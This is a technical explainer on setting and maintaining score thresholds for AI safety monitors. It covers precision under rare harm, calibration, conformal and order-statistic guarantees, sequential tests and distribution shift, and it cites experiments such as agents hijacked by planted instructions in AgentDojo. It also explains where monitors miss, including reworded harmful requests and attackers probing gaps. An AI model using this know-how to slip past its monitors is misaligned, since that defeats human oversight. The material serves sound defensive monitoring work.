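# Setting and maintaining thresholds for reference-free safety monitors in deployment

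## What a threshold on a single output does

A safety monitor is software that checks the outputs of an AI system, or the posts on a social platform, and triggers an action when one looks harmful. Companies run monitors alongside chatbots, coding agents, email services and video sites, usually because nobody could read everything. Most monitors give each item a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious item. When a score passes a threshold the operator set beforehand, the system blocks the item, hands the request to another model, takes the post down or sends the item to a person for review.

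A reference-free monitor scores one output, along with any conversation around it, without a correct answer or a rival output to compare it with. This is normal in deployment, where no one has supplied a correct answer for each chatbot reply. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* that even a reference-free score needs labelled examples to set a sensible threshold. Those labelled examples are the setting sample.

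*FlexGuard* (2026) describes a typical case, a moderation model that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. An operator acts on texts that score at least 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate enforcement, or 60 for lenient enforcement. The model and its scores are the same in all three settings.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each item is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass. The four possible outcomes are a harmful item flagged (a true alarm), a harmful item passed (a miss), a harmless item flagged (a false alarm) and a harmless item passed. Nearly every figure that people quote about monitors is a ratio of counts of these outcomes.

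- Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags, rightly or wrongly.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering.

Lowering the threshold can only raise recall and the false-positive rate, and raising it can only lower them. Neither rate depends on how common harm is, because each concerns one kind of item. Precision mixes the two kinds. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

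$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The AUROC isn't measured at any particular threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold it runs with. Suppose 6% of harmless items outscore every harmful item and the other 94% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.94, yet any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 5% catches no harmful items.

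*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation probes, small classifiers that work from a model's internal activations instead of its text. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting when an AI agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats the result as under-supported, though a probe with a true recall much above 8% would be unlikely to miss all 38.

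### Why one output is harder to judge than two

Suppose a judge model scores two answers to the same question, and something about the question pushes both scores up by the same amount $c$. It might be the topic, the language or the length of the conversation. If the task is to say which answer is worse, $c$ does no harm, because

$$(s_A + c) - (s_B + c) = s_A - s_B.$$

Answer A exceeds a fixed threshold $t$ when $s_A + c > t$, so $c$ alone can determine the result.

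Some scoring models have no natural zero. Many reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward has no probabilistic meaning and needs a further conversion step before use in safety gating.

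The part of a score that all answers to a prompt share can be large. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that when GPT-5 scored several answers to each of 5,000 prompts, 74% of the variation in scores lay between prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this variation, but it still affects which outputs cross a fixed threshold. Some of the variation is real, since 81% of the variation in the reference labels also lay between prompts. Some prompts do draw worse answers, and a monitor should register that. But a single score can't be separated into the real part of this shared component and the part that is error.

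Judges may also discriminate more finely when they see two items together. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that separate scores tied 60% of the time and direct comparisons 4%. Counting ties as half right, agreement with the reference was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for direct comparisons. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also reports an advantage for comparison, using two other judges. However, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that prompting for one score at a time tended to work better than prompting for comparisons when the aim was to measure properties of texts. The evidence that comparison improves discrimination is therefore mixed, but a shared offset cancels in either case because that follows from arithmetic.

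A small offset matters so much because strict thresholds sit far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold at 3.09 flags 0.1% of them. If every score then rises by 0.5, the same threshold flags 0.48% of them, nearly five times as many. Suppose harmful scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, centred at 4.37 before the rise. Recall then increases from 90% to about 96%, while the AUROC stays at 0.999.

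Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured an offset of this sort. Their detectors score the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent. They trained one detector, a logistic regression, on four domains, such as email and banking, and tested it on a fifth whose tools were absent from the training data. The lack of familiar tools alone raised every score by 1.65 to 1.90 on the log-odds scale. With the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%. The loss in AUROC was too small to distinguish from zero in two of the five domains.

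### When harm is rare

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Precision is 90 out of roughly 1,090, or 8%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. This can happen even if the monitor has no fault, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1. Flagging a tiny fraction of the harmless outputs therefore produces far more alarms than flagging nearly all of the harmful ones. After the offset of 0.5, there would be 96 true alarms and about 4,800 false ones, and precision would be 2%.

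Published test results rarely show how far precision falls when attacks are rare. In eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items. Their own logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.004. Tools that predict violence by released defendants have the same problem. For a tool with an AUROC of 0.70, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a precision of about 70% when half the people offend and about 10% when 3% do.

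Because most items are harmless, the false-positive rate largely determines how much work the reviewers have. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% sends analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. It would be hard to tell those two rates apart with a test set of a few hundred emails.

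The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. A monitor may score an agent at every step, and an alarm at any step interrupts the user's task. If each check has false-positive rate $p$ and the checks are independent, a harmless task with $n$ checks raises at least one false alarm with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In Gao's example, ten checks with a 5% false-positive rate would trigger an alarm on 40% of harmless tasks.

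Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Eleven false alarms for each real catch may be acceptable if an alarm sends the output to a slower and better classifier, but they are indefensible if it closes someone's account.

### Putting a price on the two errors

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability $p$ of being harmful, flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and passing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

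$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, which also allows for costs of correct decisions. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. So it can be right to act against an item that is very probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

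The rule requires a probability, and a monitor's score is often not one. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of items scored 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Calibration is fragile because it depends on the base rate. Suppose harm becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the item. That factor stays the same while the base-rate odds fall about tenfold, so an item that had a 0.5 probability of being harmful (odds of 1 to 1) now has a probability of about 0.09 (odds of 1 to 10). An operator who considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms has a threshold of 0.1 and should now let that item pass, but the monitor still scores it 0.5 and flags it. Elkan proves an exact formula for converting scores from one base rate to another, but using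 it to correct the scores requires knowing the new base rate, which operators seldom do.

The usual measure of how far scores are from frequencies is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by the confidence the model attached to them, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

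$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration error for nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Newer guards can do better. The best one in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) averages just under 9%, though Qwen3Guard's confidence is much less reliable there, even though it ranks items very well. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one guard's error falls from 4.3% to 1.5% after a simple rescaling. Another guard, which reasons in text before its verdict, gives 99.8% of items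 a score of practically zero or one, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes almost no verdicts.

A low calibration error on live traffic is limited evidence that a monitor will work well with the cost rule. The rule depends on accuracy near the threshold, and few items lie there when harm is rare. In the million-output example, a monitor that gave every output a zero probability of harm would have a calibration error of only 0.01%, yet it would catch no harmful outputs.

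Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the monitor with the same possible combinations of recall and false-positive rate, as Bista and colleagues note. It changes only which score corresponds to a probability of 1%. An operator who sets the threshold from a limit on false positives therefore doesn't need calibrated scores.

Many papers don't specify how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and pick the threshold that maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, a difference that medical statisticians call Youden's J. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method still weights one error against the other, and that the base rate sets the weighting. The method treats one miss as being as bad as three false alarms when a quarter of patients are ill, and one false alarm as being as bad as three misses when three quarters are ill. At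 a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a miss counts for 9,999 false alarms. In the bell-curve example, this puts the threshold at 2.19 instead of 3.09. Each day, the monitor then catches eight or nine more harmful outputs and raises about 14,400 false alarms instead of 1,000. Someone guarding against help with a biological weapon may well accept that weighting, but it is a strange default. The threshold of 3.09 is the best choice if a miss is about 190 times as bad as a false alarm.

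Another choice is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that it catches all of them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) reports both choices for three toxicity classifiers, tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. For the BERT classifier, Youden's method gives a threshold of 0.48, which catches 86 harmful texts and flags 6 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.13, the lowest harmful score, catches all 100 but flags 59 harmless ones. For the GPT-2 classifier, the same change raises the number of harmless texts flagged from 25 to 83. Only the largest classifier, built on Llama 3.1 8B, separated the texts well enough for the two thresholds to coincide, at 0.80.

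Even then, the perfect recall did not hold on a larger sample. Across 10,000 harmful texts from the same dataset, the three classifiers' lowest scores were 0.070, 0.002 and 0.003, all far below the thresholds meant to catch every harmful text. The lowest score in a sample is a poor guide to the lowest score that harmful texts can get. If a new harmful text comes from the same source as 100 known ones, it has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below them all. That estimate does not apply to attackers looking for gaps, because their texts do not come from the same source. A single harmless text mislabelled as harmful can also lower the threshold a lot.

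### What can change after the threshold is set

Distribution shift is a difference between the items used to set the threshold and the items the monitor now receives. It covers several changes with different symptoms. A change in the scoring software can also make the threshold unsuitable, even when the traffic stays the same. The table assumes that harm is rare and that each change happens alone.

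| Change | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm becomes rarer | same | same | falls | hardly moves |
| Harmless items look more suspicious | same | rises | falls | rises |
| Harmful items look less suspicious | falls | same | falls | hardly moves |
| The scorer adds a constant to every score | rises | rises | usually falls | rises |

Harmless traffic can change without anyone behaving badly, and a fixed threshold can then flag a different share of it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection of ordinary users' chatbot conversations. On a second public collection of the same kind, those thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. The mix of harmless items matters just as much for precision. The logistic regression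 of Abbasi and colleagues flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 with the ordinary sessions and 0.039 with the hard ones.

Changes in harmful traffic affect recall. When Karne varied the wording of 647 harmful requests but kept their intent fixed, the guard model WildGuard flagged from 99% down to 54% of them at the same threshold, depending on the wording. Its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.96, so a team tracking AUROC would have seen little sign of the lost recall.

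The scorer changes when a vendor updates a guard model, someone edits its instructions, or a developer replaces the model whose activations a probe uses. In practice, several of these changes happen together, and their effects on the totals can partly cancel out. For example, a product launch in a new country may bring new languages, harmless topics not seen before, and a different share of abusers in the same week.

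### The misses that nobody reads

The flag rate barely changes when recall falls. In the million-output example, a drop in recall from 90% to 45% reduces daily alarms from about 1,090 to about 1,045, a change that ordinary variation would hide. A team cannot determine recall by reviewing every flagged output either. If it finds 90 true alarms a day, there could be 100 harmful outputs and a recall of 90%, or 900 harmful outputs and a recall of 10%. The flag rate and precision would be practically the same in both cases. The monitor would miss 10 harmful outputs in the first case and 810 in the second, but a team that reviews only flagged outputs would not see them.

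Estimating how many unflagged outputs are misses takes much more review than estimating how many flagged outputs are false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same imbalance for errors in labels that AI systems assign to data. A modest sample of the flagged items gives their error rate directly, but a sample of the unflagged items consists almost entirely of correct decisions, so it has to be large to be useful for estimating misses. If there are 10 misses among 998,910 unflagged outputs, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 90% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 260,000.

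User reports fill only part of this gap. Someone who receives an abusive message may complain, but someone who asked a chatbot for harmful help and got it has no reason to. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators found 27 harmful posts in a random sample from the public social network Bluesky. The moderation service had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. All 6 labels came from the automated system and none from human moderators, which the paper attributes to moderators usually reviewing only what users report or the system surfaces. Estimating recall requires an audit sample, drawn by a known random rule from the whole stream, including unflagged items, and then labelled carefully.

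## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee: two experiments of 2026

Suppose a team wants its monitor to flag at most 1% of harmless outputs. It scores 1,000 harmless outputs and sets the threshold so that exactly 10 exceed it. Even if new outputs come from the same source, the monitor's long-run false-positive rate has a 58% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being about 1.7% or more. This is because the 1,000 outputs are a random sample, and a sample that happens to contain few high-scoring outputs leads to a threshold that is too low.

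Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed the problem by simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 items that a classifier should not flag, and set a threshold on each so that at most 5% of those items exceeded it. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate under 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the estimate over five parts of the data, did no better.

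Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two remedies on monitors that watch a language model's output while the model is still producing it. After each step, which may be a token (a word or part of one), a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation, the monitor receives a new score. It raises an alarm the first time a score passes the threshold. A sequence of steps therefore triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so both remedies can work with one number per sequence. (In the paper a low score means danger, but reversing the scale changes nothing else.)

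### A limit that holds on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, adds a small correction to the count of false alarms. The team collects $n$ harmless sequences and, for each possible threshold $t$, computes the share $\hat R(t)$ of them whose highest score exceeds $t$. It then makes that share slightly worse, as if one more harmless sequence had joined the sample and triggered a false alarm. The chosen threshold is the lowest $t$ at which the worsened share stays within the limit $\alpha$:

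$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If $k$ sequences in the sample exceed $t$, the left side equals $(k+1)/(n+1)$. With 999 harmless sequences and a 1% limit, the condition becomes $(k+1)/1000 \le 0.01$, which allows nine false alarms in the sample. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score.

One imaginary false alarm is enough because a new harmless sequence from the same source as the 999 is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. Its score exceeds the tenth-highest of the 999 only if it ranks in the top ten of the 1,000, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If scores tie, the chance is lower. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor.

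The 1% is an average over possible samples as well as new sequences, as the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. A team that draws one sample gets one threshold, and its true false-positive rate may be above 1%. If the threshold allows nine false alarms among 999 sequences, this happens for 46% of possible samples, and lower rates for the rest bring the average down to 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a single split could easily exceed 10%.

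The proof also requires the error to move in only one direction as the threshold moves. False alarms meet this requirement, since raising the threshold can only reduce them. The combined loss from false alarms and misses may not, because it can fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the original method can fail by almost any amount for such errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for these cases and for rules with several adjustable numbers, such as a monitor with one threshold for review and another for blocking.

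### A limit that holds for 95% of samples

An operator who sets one threshold may prefer protection against an unlucky sample. The other method that Schirmer and colleagues tested offers this, and it comes from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). For each threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate, which the true rate stays below in, say, 95% of samples. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. Bates and colleagues trace the idea to the tolerance regions of 1940s statistics.

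A sequence either triggers a false alarm or doesn't, so the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. Let $t^*$ be the score that exactly 1% of harmless sequences exceed. The team's threshold breaks the 1% limit only if it lies below $t^*$. Suppose the threshold is the fifth-highest of 999 scores. It lies below $t^*$ only if at most four of the scores reached $t^*$. On average about ten should reach it, and the binomial chance of four or fewer is 2.9%. If the threshold were the sixth-highest score, the chance of breaking the limit would be 6.7%, above the 5% the team accepts. So 95% confidence allows at most four false alarms in the sample, compared with nine under conformal risk control.

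In general, the team may allow $a$ false alarms among $n$ harmless sequences if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{a} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a bad threshold. Tong and colleagues derived this as a rule about order statistics, which are scores identified by their rank in a sorted sample. Their starting point was Neyman-Pearson hypothesis testing, which first limits the error that matters more and then makes the other error as small as that limit allows. The rule works with any scoring method. In their simulation, it kept the true rate within 5% for at least 95% of the datasets.

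Schirmer and colleagues used the slightly looser Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which also covers errors that vary in degree. For 999 sequences, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it allows only three false alarms. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound whenever an error either happens or doesn't, so a team that wants to limit false alarms has no reason to use the looser one.

Extra confidence requires a higher threshold. A threshold at the fifth-highest of 999 scores flags 0.5% of harmless traffic on average, half the rate the operator was willing to accept. The resulting loss of recall depends on the monitor. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the centres of the harmless and harmful scores are 4.37 standard deviations apart, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces recall from 98% to 96%. If the centres are only 2 standard deviations apart, as in the simulation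 of Tong and colleagues, recall drops from 37% to 28%. A larger sample recovers most of the loss, since with 10,000 harmless sequences the rule permits 83 false alarms, or 0.83%.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

The most cautious choice that still uses the sample is to put the threshold at the highest harmless score, so that the sample contains no false alarms. That threshold breaks the limit only if none of the $n$ sequences came from the top $\alpha$ of harmless traffic. The chance of this is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Requiring $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$ and taking logarithms gives the smallest sample that can support any threshold:

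$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because $\log(1-\alpha)$ is negative. For conformal risk control, the corresponding condition is $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, which requires a sample only about a third as large.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed, limit on average | Harmless cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
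| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, the only threshold that meets the condition is infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. These minimums are also poor targets. With 59 cases, a threshold at the highest score flags an average of 1 harmless sequence in 60, or 1.7%, when the operator would accept 5%. Bista and colleagues used a BERT phishing classifier to measure how thresholds for a 1% limit varied with sample size. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% at every size. Its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails and 0.2 points with 1,000, so some of the small samples produced thresholds with false-positive rates above the limit. They recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails.

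More data cannot help much if many items share a score. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values. A threshold chosen on an ordinary validation set to allow 1% false positives allowed 4.0%. The set held 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for chance to explain the excess. The coarse scores are a more likely cause, because moving a threshold past one value changes the verdict on a whole group of emails. Conformal risk control, applied to 2,000 other legitimate emails, lowered the false positive rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

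GPT-4o produced only ten different scores, so its threshold fitted the 1% limit even less closely. The conformal threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and had a recall of 56.4%, while the ordinary threshold flagged 1.5% and had a recall of 88.7%. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The gain came from the better scores, because conformal methods don't change how the emails are ranked. Bista and colleagues would reject the ten-score version of GPT-4o for this job, even though its threshold met the limit.

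### One threshold against sequential tests

A single threshold ignores how scores develop over a sequence. Four mildly worrying scores in a row might be better evidence of failure than one high score, but only the highest one counts. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compared their thresholds with the method of Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, which uses the whole history of scores. After each step $t$, it estimates the ratio

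$$M_t = \frac{\text{likelihood of the scores so far in a run that fails}}{\text{likelihood of the scores so far in a run that succeeds}}$$

and raises an alarm when the ratio gets large enough.

One version has a fixed cut-off at $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would ensure that at most 5% of successful runs ever reached 20, however long they went on. In practice, small classifiers learn the ratios from data, and errors in the ratios can break the limit. The other version sets its cut-off by applying the order-statistic rule to the highest ratio reached in each of a set of labelled successful runs, so its limit holds with high confidence even if the ratios are inaccurate.

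Schirmer and colleagues ran the comparison on three datasets. The first was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a failure is a wrong final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitor's scores came from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled the final answers by comparing them with the known solutions, which the monitor never saw.

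Across ten runs, both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within their limits. The ratio test with a fixed cut-off exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral. It also had the highest recall at small limits, but the comparison is unfair because it raised more false alarms than the other methods were allowed. The ratio test with a cut-off set from data had about the same recall as the single threshold with a confidence bound. Conformal risk control caught more than the confidence-bound method, as expected from its looser guarantee. The single thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the ratio tests took much longer.

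The other two collections concerned harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges with a chatbot, which a small model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data scored for harm token by token. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The guard model Llama Guard scored these conversations after each turn. Every method kept false alarms within the limits on both collections. On FineHarm, the single thresholds had the highest recall, close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, the ratio test with a cut-off set from data did best, but recall with Llama Guard's scores levelled off below 80%. The single thresholds again raised their alarms earlier.

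The quality of the scores made more difference than the choice of method. In a further test on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model with a score that takes almost no computation, the lowest probability that Mistral had assigned to any token in a step. At a limit of about 30%, recall dropped from over 90% to around 50%, though every false-alarm guarantee still applied. The limits in that test ran from 5% to 50%, far above what a chatbot service could tolerate, so the results are weak evidence about which method would work best at 0.1%.

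The finding on speed also needs care because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures that a monitor caught. A monitor that catches difficult failures near the end of a sequence therefore gets a worse average than one that misses them. Sadhuka and colleagues had reported the opposite ordering. In their experiments with MATH, at a 30% limit, their ratio test stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative, including a single threshold set by the same order-statistic rule, took at least 6.8. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the ratio test caught 78% of failures at a 40% limit and the single threshold caught 36%. But the single threshold flagged only 12% of successful runs, far fewer than the limit allowed, while the ratio test flagged 31%. The two groups used different models and scorers, and may also have averaged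 delay differently. Whether a sequential test is worth the extra effort seems to depend on the scorer, and a team can find out by trying both methods on its own data.

### Many checks on one task

In Gao's example of an agent under repeated checks, a 5% false-positive rate per check became 40% per task over ten independent checks. Over twenty checks it would be 64%. According to Gao, if the ten checks aren't independent, the rate per task can range from 5%, when they all raise false alarms on the same tasks, to 50%, when their false alarms never coincide. To keep the false-positive rate per task at 5% over ten independent checks, each check would need a rate of about 0.5%.

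Taking the highest score per task avoids any assumption about how the checks are related. The team labels whole tasks, records the highest score for each harmless one and sets the threshold from those scores. Gao did this for activation monitors in four settings, applying the order-statistic rule with 95% confidence. The table gives the results for the main activation monitor in each setting. "Allowed" is the number of false alarms the rule permitted in the sample used to set the threshold, and figures separated by a slash are for limits of 5% and 10%. The refusal figures exclude test requests that also appeared in the training data.

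| What the monitor predicts | Harmless cases in the sample | Allowed | False-positive rate on the test | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request with high stakes | 69 | 0 / 2 | 1.0% / 2.0% | 50% / 65% |
| A model will refuse a request | 372 | 11 / 27 | 1.8% / 6.4% | 71% / 77% |
| An agent will obey planted instructions | 100 | 1 / 4 | 0% / 18.7% | 5% / 53% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 23 | no threshold | none | none |

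In the first two settings, false alarms stayed within their limits. Recall was below the 80% Gao had required in advance, although the AUROC was above 0.94 in both.

The test with planted instructions used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with email, chat and other tools while an attacker hides commands in the data it reads. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the attacker's text and before its next action. Each case was ten attempts at the same task. A single false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor, a rule meant for systems that retry tasks.

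A secondary monitor in this test, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. It also raised no false alarms on 75 harmless cases. At the 10% setting it caught only 4 harmful cases. The AUROC compared individual attempts, while the alarms applied to cases of ten attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the main activation monitor and a monitor that read the visible text each caught only 2 harmful cases at the 5% setting. The sample was large enough to set the thresholds, but too few harmful cases scored above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

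The thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate failed in another way. The activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless cases (18.7%). The text monitor and a monitor that combined text and activations each flagged 15 (20.0%). Under the order-statistic rule, there was 95% confidence that the activation monitor's true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. If the test cases and the cases used to set the threshold had been independent draws from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the two sets of cases differed. They used different user tasks. Cases built on the same user task also resemble each other, so 100 cases may have contained less independent information than the formula assumes.

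Errors can also be concentrated in one part of the traffic even when the overall rate is low. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14% of those in the Slack part of the benchmark. A guarantee for traffic as a whole does not cover each product or group of users separately. Setting a separate limit for each would require a sample of at least the minimum size from each.

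The browser-agent test had too few harmless cases to set a threshold under its standard, so the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao refuses to report the lack of false alarms as a success. The cases came from templates, each describing one kind of task in customer-management software, and only 23 independent templates were harmless. A 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases and a 10% limit needs 29. The test data alone held 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same template are not separate evidence about new templates. Conformal risk control, a weaker standard, would have allowed a threshold at either limit with 23 cases, though the threshold for 10% would have had about a 32% chance of breaking its limit.

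Retrying makes high recall harder. With a threshold set for one attempt per case, Gao's text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting. With a threshold set for ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. The two sets of cases are small and different, but the drop is expected, because the highest of ten harmless scores is usually higher than a single one. A threshold tested on single attempts therefore cannot simply be reused in a system that retries.

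### When new traffic differs from the sample

Both guarantees assume that new harmless cases resemble those in the sample, which does not stay true for long in a live service. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The order-statistic rule requires the slightly stronger condition that cases are independent draws from one distribution.

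Bista and colleagues state that when harmless traffic changes, the average false-positive rate of a conformal threshold can be as high as $\alpha + d$, where $\alpha$ is the intended limit and $d$ is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event). If $d$ is 0.01, the rate can reach 11% under a 10% limit, which hardly matters, but it can reach 1.1% under a 0.1% limit, which is eleven times the limit. Strict limits are therefore the most vulnerable to small changes in traffic, such as one that affects one harmless output in a hundred.

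In practice, the scorer affects how far the false-positive rate exceeds its limit when the data change. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for BERT with a 1% false-positive limit, using legitimate emails from the energy company Enron. On the SpamAssassin collection, the rate was 2.1%. Adding SpamAssassin emails to the sample used to set the threshold lowered the rate to 1.1%. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% when the threshold was set on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, but Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions. Real users can produce the same effect, as they did for Karne's monitors.

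A difference in conversation length between the sample and deployment is easy to overlook. Suppose harmless conversations in the sample have ten turns, the checks are independent, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation. If harmless conversations in deployment grow to forty turns, the rate rises to 18.5%, although no single turn looks more suspicious than before. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a constant threshold does not account for scores that tend to change with the step number, and suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work.

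The way a team collects harmless examples can also bias the threshold. If the team uses emails that the monitor has already cleared, the sample lacks the highest-scoring harmless emails, and the threshold comes out too low. Harmful items mislabelled as harmless can make it too high. In the example with 999 sequences, four may score above the threshold, so five mislabelled attacks with very high scores would raise it to the lowest of their scores. The false-positive limit would still hold, but the monitor would miss most attacks.

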